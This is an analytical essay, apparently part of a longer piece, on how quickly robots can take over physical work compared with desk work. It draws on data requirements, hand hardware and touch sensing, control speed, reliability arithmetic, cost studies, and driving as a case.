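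The comparison overstates the compute devoted to robotics in one way, because it includes the compute used to train any language or vision model inside the robot model. The largest training effort specific to robots took about 10^23 FLOP, a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for the language model Grok 4. Newer robot models may have raised the 1% simply by including larger language models, without using any more robot data. However, the comparison leaves out the compute for running simulators, as well as some important models, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, for which Epoch AI had no good estimate.

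Epoch AI's evidence that data are the cause comes partly from conversations with robotics experts, so it isn't independent of what people like Goldberg believe. Epoch AI also names hardware as a possible constraint.

Compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so a hundredfold gap amounts to about three years of growth. On Epoch AI's trend lines, robot models in August 2025 used about as much compute as frontier models had in the autumn of 2022. In *Gemini Robotics*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host independently estimates that robotics is three to four years behind language models. If companies found enough useful data, they could close the compute gap quickly, because the computers already exist.

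### Desk work that leaves few records

The data argument also implies slow progress in automating some cognitive work. Much of a senior manager's job happens in conversations that nobody writes down. The results of a decision may take years to appear, they also depend on many other things, and a company can't repeat the same year with a different strategy. The data argument therefore implies that management should be automated late, whereas Erdil's evolutionary argument implies that it should be automated early.

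The lack of records for some desk work is a serious problem for anyone who uses the supply of data to predict that all desk work will be automated first. The problem is partly offset because these records are cheaper to make than records of physical work. A company can save its managers' emails, meetings and screen activity with software it mostly already has, while recording a plumber's work takes special sensors or a robot. But a recording of a meeting doesn't show whether the decision was good, and employees may object to being recorded.

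Some physical work also produces excellent data. A car can record its camera footage together with the driver's steering and braking, a pairing that a video of a plumber lacks. Driverless taxis therefore fit the data argument better than Erdil's, although driving also takes little dexterity. The data argument favours work that people can record and check easily, which includes programming and driving but not necessarily management.

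### Several sources growing at once

Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years also depends on robots collecting data at a constant rate, but the rate is rising. Suppose companies collect one year of data in the first year. If the amount they collect doubles every year, the total passes 100,000 years in the 17th year. If it triples every year, the total passes that mark in the 12th year, and if it grows tenfold, in the sixth. The largest training sets grew at least tenfold between 2024 and 2026, though much of the new data came from people or simulators instead of robots.

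In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, Paxton works out what a large company could do by combining sources. He aims for 2 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 2 in 2023. At ten useful tokens a second, one robot would need about 6,300 years. He multiplies this by ten because no robot collects useful data every second, and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years. Then he assumes 1,000 robots, with ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data:

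70,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years

Paxton thinks this would cost about a billion dollars. But the last two divisions should not be multiplied together. A year of robot data plus ten years of simulation and ten of video gives 21 years of data, not 100, so the project would take about 3.3 years. Reaching the 20 trillion tokens implied by Goldberg's figure would take 33 years, or a little over three years with 10,000 robots.

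Those times are still far shorter than 100,000 years, and a rich company could achieve them if the sources can substitute for one another. Paxton admits that the sources may not be interchangeable. The hardest part of robotics could be the contact between the gripper and the object, which simulators get wrong and video doesn't record. In that case only real robot data would count, and his 1,000 robots would need 70 years.

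## What robot bodies, touch and real-time control add to the problem

Unlimited training data would not give a robot more sensitive fingers or a longer-lasting battery. Some physical work may stay out of reach because of the robot's hardware, however good its control policy is. The amount of such work matters for the forecast because a company can update software overnight but needs months or years to develop new hardware.

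### Hands, motors and heat

A human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom (separate ways its joints can bend or turn) and about 17,000 touch receptors. Some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, according to the newsletter Second Thoughts. Late in 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that the best ones match or surpass human hands in dexterity. "Dexterity" must mean movement here, because in the same article the roboticist Ludovic Righetti says robot hands are less sensitive than human ones. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch.

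Some companies have packed thousands of touch sensors into one robotic fingertip, but according to Second Thoughts, none has made them tough enough for heavy use. Rodney Brooks points out in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that the most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, a mid-1960s design with two fingers that move together and apart. He says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

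Wear is a less visible problem. Wires that run through a joint bend whenever it moves, and eventually they break. Reflex, a robot company in Brooklyn, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. A joint that bends once every two seconds for 16 hours a day would reach that number in just under two years.

Stronger motors also produce more heat and drain the battery faster, and a bigger battery adds weight that the motors then have to move. A human-sized robot already gives off about twice as much heat as a person and can't cool itself by sweating. Two-legged robots typically run for a few hours on a charge. Second Thoughts describes overheating as a serious challenge for continuous work, but batteries as unlikely to be the limiting factor, since an owner could swap packs or run a cable to the robot.

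### Working near people

Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot. Two-legged robots balance using powerful motors that can swing a leg out very quickly. If the robot still falls, its fast-moving metal limbs may hit someone.

How safe a small humanoid seems to stand beside is a poor guide to how safe a large one is. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has 2³ = 8 times the mass. It also falls from twice the height, so the fall releases 8 × 2 = 16 times as much energy. Brooks gives a factor of eight for the energy that the motors put in, and adds that it could be worse.

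Stopping safely is also harder for a humanoid than for a driverless taxi. A car that can't handle a situation can brake or pull over, which makes driving easier to automate than its speed and danger suggest. A humanoid that freezes may topple onto the person it was helping, or leave a pan on a lit stove.

Engineers can avoid some of this by using wheels. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, recommends a wheeled base with arms and a head. (Robust.AI's robots have wheels, so both men have a commercial interest in the comparison.) Another option is to keep people away from the robot. In a comment on Brooks's essay, someone apparently from Agility Robotics, which makes the two-legged robot Digit, wrote that the industry already accepts robots in separate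 work areas, and called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave them. Brooks replied, "Please don't hold your breath". Separate work areas suit warehouses but not care work, where a robot would have to touch people to do things like help them out of bed.

### One grasp at several speeds

A robot also has to react quickly, and large models are slow. According to *UniFS* (2026), robots that depend on large vision-language models update their control only 1 to 10 times a second. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) enlarged the model from 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters, and the control rate fell from 9.7 to 4.1 updates a second. At the lower rate, a dropped glass falls 29 centimetres in the 244 milliseconds between updates.

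Engineers therefore split the work between a slow planner and faster controllers. The humanoid company Figure uses three layers, which it describes in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. A large model interprets the scene and chooses what to do. A policy turns camera images, touch and joint positions into target positions for the joints 200 times a second. A small network of 10 million parameters then handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. If such a robot picked up a wet glass, the layers would divide the work roughly like this:

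1. The planner finds the glass in the camera image and sets the goal of carrying it to the counter. It can take a second over this, because the glass isn't going anywhere.
2. The policy moves the arm and opens the fingers, correcting their path as the view changes.
3. The fingers close until the fingertip sensors register enough force. Figure's sensors can detect about 3 grams, the weight of a paperclip or two.
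4. The arm lifts, and the weight of the glass pulls the robot forward. The fastest controller adjusts the legs and torso to keep it upright.
5. The glass starts to slip, so the policy tightens the grip. At 200 updates a second, even a glass in free fall would drop only about 0.1 millimetres before the next one.

If the glass falls despite this, the planner has to decide what to do about the pieces.

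People manage the same grasp with much slower reactions. Zangrandi, D'Alonzo and colleagues (2021), in *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction*, put the first reflex at 25 to 50 milliseconds after a disturbance and a more sophisticated one at 50 to 70. Deliberate responses come later. A glass in free fall would drop about 2 centimetres in 70 milliseconds. People usually catch the slip earlier because the edge of the fingertip starts to slide while its centre still holds. Willemet, Huloux and Wiertlewski (2022), in *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage*, found that how the skin deforms at this stage is enough to predict whether an object is about to slide. People also grip objects about 10% to 40% harder than necessary, which gives them a little more time to react.

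A camera can miss signs that an object is about to slip. *Grip force control under sudden change of friction* reports that people tightened their grip when a surface became more slippery, even though the object hadn't moved. A robot without this sense of touch has to react faster once the object moves, or squeeze harder from the start and risk breaking it. Soft skin and springy tendons also absorb small errors that a stiff robot has to correct with its motors. The need to update 1,000 times a second therefore comes partly from how today's robots are built, and a softer robot with better touch might need fewer updates.

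Splitting the work between a large model and a faster part seems to solve much of the problem of slow models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave the fast part of their system its own camera input, so that it could combine a fresh image with slightly old output from the large model. They also trained it on deliberately mismatched pairs of images and outputs so that it could handle the delay. The system maintained 20 updates a second at every model size. On a real humanoid, it picked up and placed an object in 23 of 24 attempts, compared with 16 of 24 for the unsplit version, but in simulation the improvement was only one to six percentage points.

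So the slowness of large models is not a lasting reason to expect robots to arrive late. But a better planner mostly improves the first step of the grasp and does little for the last, which depends on a fast controller and touch sensing in the fingers.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks's 2025 essay is the best-known argument that this last part will take a long time. He says humanoids won't become dexterous if companies train them mainly on video of people's hands, as Figure and Tesla were then planning to do.

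Brooks starts from the successes of machine learning in speech, images and text. In each case, he says, engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered. For speech, they could use decades of work by telephone engineers on which parts of a sound a listener needs. Touch has no such history, and nobody has a good way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else. Brooks concludes that more video would only add to the wrong kind of data. He also doubts that robots should learn a policy that maps each sensation directly to a movement, since people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

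To show how much touch matters, he describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Other experiments support this. According to *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation*, people who lose touch feedback often drop things even though they grip too hard.

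But the woman did light the match, and she had spent her life learning to use fingertips that could feel. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a robot that had never had touch might learn to rely on something else. Brooks replied that he was only ruling out ordinary cameras on their own. Another commenter compared his argument with the old belief that machines couldn't master language without experience of the things words refer to. Brooks had conceded in the essay that the success of language models surprised him too. The comparison is a fair reason to be cautious about his argument, though robots still have no source of training data comparable to the web.

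In September 2025 Holson supplied a more direct test by publishing 15 household challenges for humanoids, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months the robotics company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them with robots that had no force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. A camera on the robot's wrist records its rubber fingers deforming or a knife pressing into bread, and the robot's control policy can apparently learn to estimate force from those images.

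This is strong evidence that some delicate work doesn't have to wait for artificial skin. It doesn't refute everything Brooks argued, because he was mainly criticizing training on video of people, and these policies learned from teleoperation. They also failed often, with an average success rate of 52% according to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). And a camera doesn't help much when a hand has to find keys at the bottom of a bag, which is one of Brooks's examples. Holson says nobody knows yet how robots will do that.

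Figure has since moved closer to Brooks's position by adding palm cameras and touch sensors to its robot's hands. Figure says these allow the robot to do tasks it previously couldn't, such as picking a single pill out of an organiser, but these are the company's own demonstrations. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* calls another Figure demonstration a notable improvement if the robot really worked without human help.

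Chris Paxton, whose data estimates are much more optimistic than Goldberg's, also rejects Brooks's conclusion, according to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. The evidence so far suggests that Brooks underestimated what robots can do with cameras, but that evidence comes from demonstrations, while his forecast is about profitable use.

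### Using a human operator as a test

Teleoperation can separate the limits of a robot's body from the limits of its control. If a person can do a task by controlling the robot remotely, the body is good enough for that task, and any failure when the robot works alone must come from its policy or how the policy uses the robot's sensors.

Physical Intelligence's robots passed this test on every challenge they learned, since operators had to demonstrate each task before a policy could copy it. The policies then failed about half the time with the same arms and grippers, so control was the main obstacle. On two of the hardest challenges, the obstacle was the body, and better software wouldn't have helped. The robot couldn't peel an orange without a tool, and its gripper was too wide to fit inside a dress-shirt sleeve and turn it the right way out, although a narrower gripper would be a fairly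 modest change.

Surgical robots are a more impressive case because they can do very fine work under human control. Surgeons cut and stitch through the robots' arms, and for many years did so with almost no force feedback. But these are specialised machines mounted on a cart or table, and their success doesn't show that a general-purpose humanoid has adequate hands.

Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence go further, arguing in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Training General Robots for Any Task* that a lack of intelligence, not hardware, has held robotics back. Their company sells that intelligence, so their claim warrants some caution, but the test supports it for tasks like folding laundry.

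The test is much less informative when the operator fails, because the connection between person and robot may be at fault. Holson notes that operators usually get no sense of touch or of the forces at the robot's wrists, and can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. He guesses from videos that they work to within 1 to 3 centimetres. A robot hand may be able to do more than any operator can make it do. OpenAI's hand, for example, learned in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube, without anyone moving its fingers.

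A successful test can also mislead. An operator who folds one shirt in five minutes shows that the robot can fold a shirt, but a laundry also needs to know whether it could fold hundreds a day for two years without overheating or snapping a wire. On a two-legged robot, software usually keeps the machine upright while the operator moves its arms, so the test counts that software as part of the body.

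A better experiment would give the same tasks to people using their own hands, to operators controlling the robot, and to the robot alone. Suppose a person needs 10 minutes to clear a table, an operator needs 40, and the robot alone needs 45. The robot's body and the operator's equipment would account for 30 of the 35 extra minutes, and a robot that copied the operator perfectly would still take four times as long as a person.

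### Copies and mistakes

Once software can do a job, a company with enough computers can start another copy in minutes. A robot's policy is just as easy to copy to identical machines, but someone has to build and maintain each additional robot, with its own motors, gears and hands.

Computers became cheap largely because engineers kept shrinking their parts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's argument that this won't work for robots, because they have to lift the same loads as people. Brooks guesses that today's robots are at most four times larger than they need to be, so shrinking them might cut their price to a quarter. Mass production can also lower prices, and humanoid prices have already fallen a long way.

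Mistakes are also more expensive in physical work. Software that writes a bad paragraph can delete it and try again, but a robot can't unbreak a glass. This matters most in long tasks. If every step has to succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. A robot that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time:

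0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To finish nine times out of ten, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right. Figure's dishwasher demonstration had 61 actions. On the same assumptions, a robot that was 99% reliable at each action would complete the sequence 54% of the time, and one that was 95% reliable would complete it 4% of the time. A video of one successful run can't show how reliable the robot is at each action.

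In real tasks, a failed step doesn't always ruin the whole task, because a worker can often notice the failure and repeat the step. The table shows what happens to the same 100-step task if the worker can retry some of the failed steps once and each attempt has a 99% chance of success.

| Share of failed steps that the worker can retry | Chance of finishing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
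| Half | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |
| All | 99% |

Programming is close to the bottom row when good automatic tests exist, because software can run the tests after each change and restore the old version if they fail. Retrying helps less when errors aren't independent. For example, a program that gets a customer's request wrong will probably get it wrong again. Some computer work, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone either.

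Robots can retry as well, but how much this helps depends on what they are handling. A robot that fails to grasp a towel can try again. In a commercial laundry-folding deployment with the robot company Weave, Physical Intelligence found that adding data from Weave's robots to the model's initial training cut instances of two or more missed grasps in a row by 42% and human interventions by half. A robot handling glassware would get fewer second chances because glass breaks, so robots may be good enough to fold laundry well before people trust them with wine glasses.

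Practice can make each step more reliable, but demonstrations alone don't seem to be enough. According to Physical Intelligence, it is fairly easy to train a robot on demonstrations to succeed half the time, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. Robots are also harder for people to supervise than software. A person can approve a payment before a program sends it, but a robot moves continuously, and it is often unclear which movement someone should have checked.

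## What robots can do in 2026 and what they cost

Robots already do some physical work reliably enough for companies to pay for it. They pick items in warehouses, inspect pipes underwater and drive taxis. They are much worse at housework, and for most jobs they cost far more than human workers.

In *Where Autonomy Works*, the Epoch AI survey that leaves out robots following a script or a human operator, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated how ready robots were for 14 tasks in February 2026. For each task, they chose the robot that did it best, whether a humanoid, an arm or a drone. They then put the task at one of five levels based on that robot's reliability, speed, cost and ability to handle new objects and places.

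| Level | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Delivering food; transporting a person through a building |
| Validated in lab | Most of the necessary abilities work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
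| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills work under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research stage | Robots have managed only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots are in real use for all three tasks that mainly involve moving from place to place, but for only one of the 11 that mainly involve handling objects, warehouse picking. The tasks aren't a random sample, and some definitions are much more demanding than others. The cooking task requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, while the underwater task requires no handling at all. Still, differences in the definitions alone can't explain a gap this large.

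### From warehouses to kitchens

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, picks and stows items ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and calls a person when it can't handle something. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads boxes from containers, but an employee has to move it into place first. According to The Week's *The robot revolution*, one Stretch can unload nearly 600 boxes an hour, almost twice as many as a person.

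Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that robots in such warehouses are over 99% reliable, possibly 99.9%. At 600 boxes an hour, that would mean six failures an hour at 99% and one every 100 minutes at 99.9%. One employee could look after many more robots at 99.9% than at 99%.

The evidence for underwater inspection is less direct. Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater vehicle, can film pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres, and its battery lasts two hours. Nobody publishes official reliability figures, so Rivière and Denain infer from several years of commercial use that such vehicles succeed well over 99% of the time. But customers might accept a lower rate if the alternative is sending down a diver.

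Laundry is the household task closest to commercial use. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate. DYNA has also folded over 200,000 towels in three months for ten commercial clients. But towels and napkins are fairly uniform, and no robot was yet folding a full range of ordinary clothes commercially when Rivière and Denain wrote.

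Robots can also tidy unfamiliar homes to some extent. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes, and the company says the model can put away clothes and make beds in other homes, though it often fails on the first try.

Furniture assembly and cooking are much further behind. A robot at Berkeley can position one type of plank while a person drives all the screws, and the last plank has special handles for the robot to hold. Zippy, a robot used by professional chefs, cooks meat at roughly 60% of human speed, but people peel and cut the ingredients first.

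Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle. They estimate that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but say that working 20 hours a day compensates for this. At those speeds it doesn't compensate fully. A robot that works 20 hours a day matches a person on an eight-hour shift only if it is no more than 2.5 times slower:

20 hours ÷ 8 hours = 2.5

A robot that works 3 times slower than a person does the equivalent of 6.7 hours of human work a day, and one that works 10 times slower does the equivalent of two. A business would need four of the slower robots to replace one worker. Slow robots make more sense in a home, because people don't mind how long the laundry takes while they are out.

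Comparisons with human speed also need care. DYNA's napkin robot supposedly worked at about 60% of human speed, but it folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds. At that ratio, a person would take about a minute to fold a napkin, so either the fold was elaborate or the human baseline was slow.

### Skills that don't transfer

Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer to new tasks and settings. For the data-related reasons described earlier, engineers usually adapt a robot to a particular task in a particular setting, and a demonstration there shows little about how the robot would perform elsewhere. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain think this suggests the robot had learned that particular lock, and nobody has shown it opening another.

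A factory can use a robot that does only one task. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. Robots usually struggle with flexible cables like the ones on these connectors, because they twist and sag, but CATL can give its robots the same kind of pack every time. Physical Intelligence's key-turning robot may be just as skilful, but few people need a robot that can open only one lock.

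Testing robots in homes is also harder than it seems, because a robot that works in a new kitchen might still fail when the dishwasher is nearly full or food has dried onto the plates. Rivière and Denain found no tests of such variations, even for the robots that had worked in unfamiliar homes.

The most visible progress since February has been in walking and running. UnHerd's *Why people hate humanoid robots* (2026) cites the Beijing half-marathon, where robots stumbled and malfunctioned in 2025 but several outpaced human runners in 2026. That shows impressive durability, which industrial robots also need. But Ken Goldberg, interviewed in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, points out that robots can excel at running and backflips while being far less dexterous than people.

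Robots still do poorly at household tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that humanoids fail at about 88% of them, citing Stanford's latest AI Index. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about half the time on their household challenges, but the company had collected training data for those specific tasks. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, fail about one attempt in three. The tests differ too much to compare these rates precisely, but the higher failure rate for humanoids is consistent with the forecast that desk work will be automated first.

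Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in May 2026 that two-legged robots would begin doing useful work alongside human tradespeople by April 2028. At a recent conference in China, the vast majority of an audience of roboticists voted no when asked whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050, and the majority grew after a debate.

### How much physical work robots could do

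Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (30 September 2026) tries to estimate what share of all physical work in the United States robots could do, which Rivière and Denain's 14 tasks can't show. The study covers about 19,000 tasks in about 900 occupations. It defines a robot as any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, including driverless cars and sorting machines as well as humanoids.

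Each task has a level from E0 to E3, based on how controlled the surroundings must be for a robot to do it. At E0, today's robots can't do the task even in a highly controlled place. At E1, they can do it only somewhere designed for them, such as an assembly line. At E2, they can do it in fairly orderly sites such as warehouses, and at E3, in unpredictable places such as public roads. The figures for physical work below come from El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026). The last column shows those figures multiplied by 46%, the share of US working time that Anthropic counts as physical.

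| Level | Share of physical work | Share of all working time |
|---|---|---|
| E0: robots can't do it | 26.3% | 12% |
| E1: only in a purpose-built setting | 49.8% | 23% |
| E2 or E3: in an orderly workplace or an unpredictable one | 23.9% | 11% |

So robots can do about 74% of physical work in at least one type of setting, or 34% of all work. This is the study's best-known result, but two-thirds of it depends on rebuilding the workplace around the robot. Only 11% of all work is physical work that robots could do without that rebuilding, in places that are orderly or have no particular order.

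The same action can have different levels in different settings. Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* gives the example of moving goods, which is easier for a robot in an adapted warehouse than on a shop shelf. Nursing and general repairs score low in any setting because they require dexterity, and nursing also requires contact with people.

Language models alone could perform or assist with tasks that take up about half of US working time. Adding robots raises the figure to about 80%. The increase is largest in transport and logistics, from under 15% to nearly 90%.

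These estimates depend heavily on Claude, which Anthropic used to judge what robots can do. A language model learns about robots mostly from what people have written, and companies write far more about successful demonstrations than about failures. The short task descriptions also leave out much of what makes a job hard.

Raters seem especially likely to assign E1 too generously, because they can imagine a purpose-built machine for almost any repetitive task, whether or not anyone could build it. If half of the tasks at E1 belonged at E0, robots could do 49% of physical work instead of 74%, and 22% of all work instead of 34%. The 11% of all work at the higher levels would stay the same.

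Anthropic offers some outside evidence for the index. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more, or grew less, in jobs with more exposure to robots. We would expect this if the index measured something real, but many of those jobs also faced competition from imports, so the pattern doesn't confirm the ratings of individual tasks.

### The price of replacing a worker

Robots are competitive with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks, by Anthropic's estimate. Hand packers are one of the few occupations where they come out ahead. A robot system costs $45,400 a year and a human packer $49,000, so the employer saves

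$49,000 − $45,400 = $3,600 a year, or about 7%.

최 (2026) adds in the Korean news report *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that robots can do 97% of a packer's work. Paying someone to do the remaining 3% would cost about $1,470 at the packer's rate. Unless the $45,400 cost already includes that, the saving falls to about $2,100, which a single expensive breakdown could eliminate.

A robot system that replaces a welder, cleaner or dishwasher costs between 3.8 and almost 6 times as much as the person. Robots have welded car bodies for decades, and the owner of an Ohio metal company told The Week that his robot arms make tricky aluminium welds two to six times faster than a person. But a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the finished work, and an employer who wants to replace her needs machines for all of that. Anthropic's ratio for welding is about five, and most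 of that cost comes from the tasks other than welding.

Robots also compete with fairly low-paid workers. People in the jobs most exposed to robots earn $22.88 an hour on average, compared with $52.97 in jobs with no exposure. Language models have an advantage because much of the work they can do is well paid and another copy of the software costs little.

Anthropic expects robots to take 40 years to become competitive for 10% of tasks if their prices keep falling at the historical rate, about 3% a year. Over that period the price would fall by 70%:

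0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

The average price of a humanoid robot from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, or about 47% a year. Anthropic assumes robot prices will fall by 3% a year, a rate that would take about 40 years to produce the same drop. The cost of a system that is now five times as expensive as a welder would fall to the welder's pay in 53 years at Anthropic's rate, or in two and a half years at Unitree's.

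But Unitree's rate is a poor guide to what employers will pay. A company's average price falls when small, cheap models make up more of its sales, even if no model becomes cheaper, which probably explains part of the 72%. The cheap robots also aren't doing the paid work. Unitree's G1 costs $13,500, and one that another company programmed to water plants poured water on the leaves and the floor. Stretch, which unloads boxes in real warehouses, costs more than 20 times as much.

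An employer also pays for installation, software, maintenance and supervision. If the robot itself makes up a third of the yearly cost of a working system, a 72% fall in its price would cut the total by only 24%. According to 최, Anthropic calculated that robots would still be competitive for only 0.8% of working time if their prices fell by 20%.

The price of a general-purpose robot seems to matter less than how much useful work it can do without help. 1X offers its humanoid Neo for $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, about an eighth of what a packer costs. But The Week reported in late 2025 that Neo needed a remote human operator, so the comparison would have to include the operator's pay.

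That makes the 40-year estimate fragile in a different way, because if better software let a cheap humanoid do a cleaner's whole job, the cost of replacing her could drop suddenly even if motors got no cheaper. Anthropic's record of past progress shows little sign of such a jump. The physical work beyond robots' abilities has shrunk by about 2% a year, and at that rate robots would take 34 years to master half of what remains. But nearly all of that record comes from before robot foundation models, so it can't show whether those models will speed up progress. I would treat 40 years as a projection of the old trend rather than a forecast.

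### Driving

Driving is the strongest evidence against the forecast that physical work will be automated last. Among occupations with at least 20,000 workers, taxi drivers have the highest robot exposure in Anthropic's study, at 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Most of the others in the top ten also involve operating vehicles or heavy machines, including forklifts, light trucks, tractors and asphalt pavers.

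Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, although companies still restrict where they operate and sometimes have people monitor them. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless trucks in remote mines. Companies have thus automated some driving while people still do most desk jobs.

Rivière and Denain attribute the difference between driving and handling objects to how much error each allows. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course and still arrive, but it will miss a glass it is reaching for if its hand is off by the same amount. Driving is also easier to simulate because a moving vehicle doesn't need to control how hard it presses on anything, so training in a simulator carries over better to the real world.

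A driverless car can safely be slightly out of position, but it can kill a child it fails to notice, and it has to recognise children at night and in the rain. This is why driverless taxis took so long to arrive. Moravec's paradox groups perception with movement, but in driving perception was the hard part, and machine learning turned out to be good at it.

The delivery robots that carry restaurant food on pavements travel at about 7 kilometres an hour and occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road. Because the robots are small and slow, this is usually just a nuisance, so companies could put them to work before they were very reliable.

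### How fast driving has improved

Automated driving came into use early, but it may have improved slowly. METR, the research organisation behind Kwa and colleagues' study of software tasks, compared it with other skills in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The comparison uses the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time.

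| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driver-assistance system | Measured differently | About 20 months |

If these trends lasted five years, Tesla's horizon would double three times and become 8 times as long. A software horizon that doubled every four months would double 15 times and become about 33,000 times as long. This difference supports the idea that AI improves faster at cognitive work than at physical work, but the comparison is between benchmark tests and real roads.

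For driving, METR used reports from Tesla owners of how far their cars went before a human took over. It converted miles to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, and the average time between them is k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). Setting this to one half gives

t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

So a car that averages an hour between takeovers has a 50% time horizon of about 42 minutes.

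Drivers may use Tesla's system mainly in conditions that suit it, which would make it look better than it is. They may also take over when the car could have handled the situation. METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the necessary data. The Tesla trend therefore doesn't show how fast the best driverless cars are improving, let alone robots that handle objects.

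A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to when a taxi can go without a driver. A model that fixes half of the bugs it attempts is useful to a programmer who checks the results, but passengers wouldn't accept a taxi that needed rescuing on half its trips. Automated driving had to become far more reliable than most software before companies could sell it without supervision, yet it still reached the market early.

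Some cognitive work, including desk work on a computer, also depends on perception and precise action. In March 2025, the best AI agents had far shorter horizons when they had to work through a screen or a web page than when they wrote code or answered questions. METR cites a sample of failures, more than three-quarters of which involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had planned its steps correctly. Agents have improved since then.

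METR doesn't seem to have published a newer comparison across domains. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page, which it still updates, mainly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and mentions other domains only in general terms. A similar series for robots would be expensive to produce, and shared tests have problems too. In RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of robot policies, but according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, teams that signed up to judge policies often didn't finish the evaluations.

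### Controlled and uncontrolled settings

Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomous robots work where the environment is "controlled or forgiving". Their distinction could also apply to desk work. A programming task with automatic tests is controlled, but running a company isn't, because competitors react. The table compares the order of automation that each distinction implies with what AI and robots can do in 2026.

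| Work | If physical work comes last | If uncontrolled work comes last | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software that has automatic tests | Early | Early | AI does many such tasks |
| Picking items in a warehouse | Late | Early | In commercial use |
| Driving a taxi | Late | Late | In service in several cities |
| Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | Late | Late | Early research |
| Running a company | Early | Late | People still do it |

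The distinction between controlled and uncontrolled settings fits better here, although five examples are too few to settle the matter and different ones might favour the other distinction. It also doesn't fit driving, since a city street is about as uncontrolled as a workplace can be. The seabed is similarly uncontrolled.

Adding "forgiving" solves this, but people could use the word to excuse any exception if they apply it only after a robot has succeeded. It needs a definition forecasters can use beforehand, based, for example, on how many centimetres of error the task allows and whether the machine can stop safely. By those criteria, driving should be automated before cooking, and delivering a parcel to the kerb before carrying it upstairs and putting it in a cupboard.

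Within physical work, the setting and the tolerance for error are better guides to what robots can do than the label "physical". The label still has some value for comparing physical work with desk work. Most desk work already happens on computers, where software can copy files, repeat steps and check results at little cost, whereas half of physical work would need someone to pay for a purpose-built setting before today's robots could do it.

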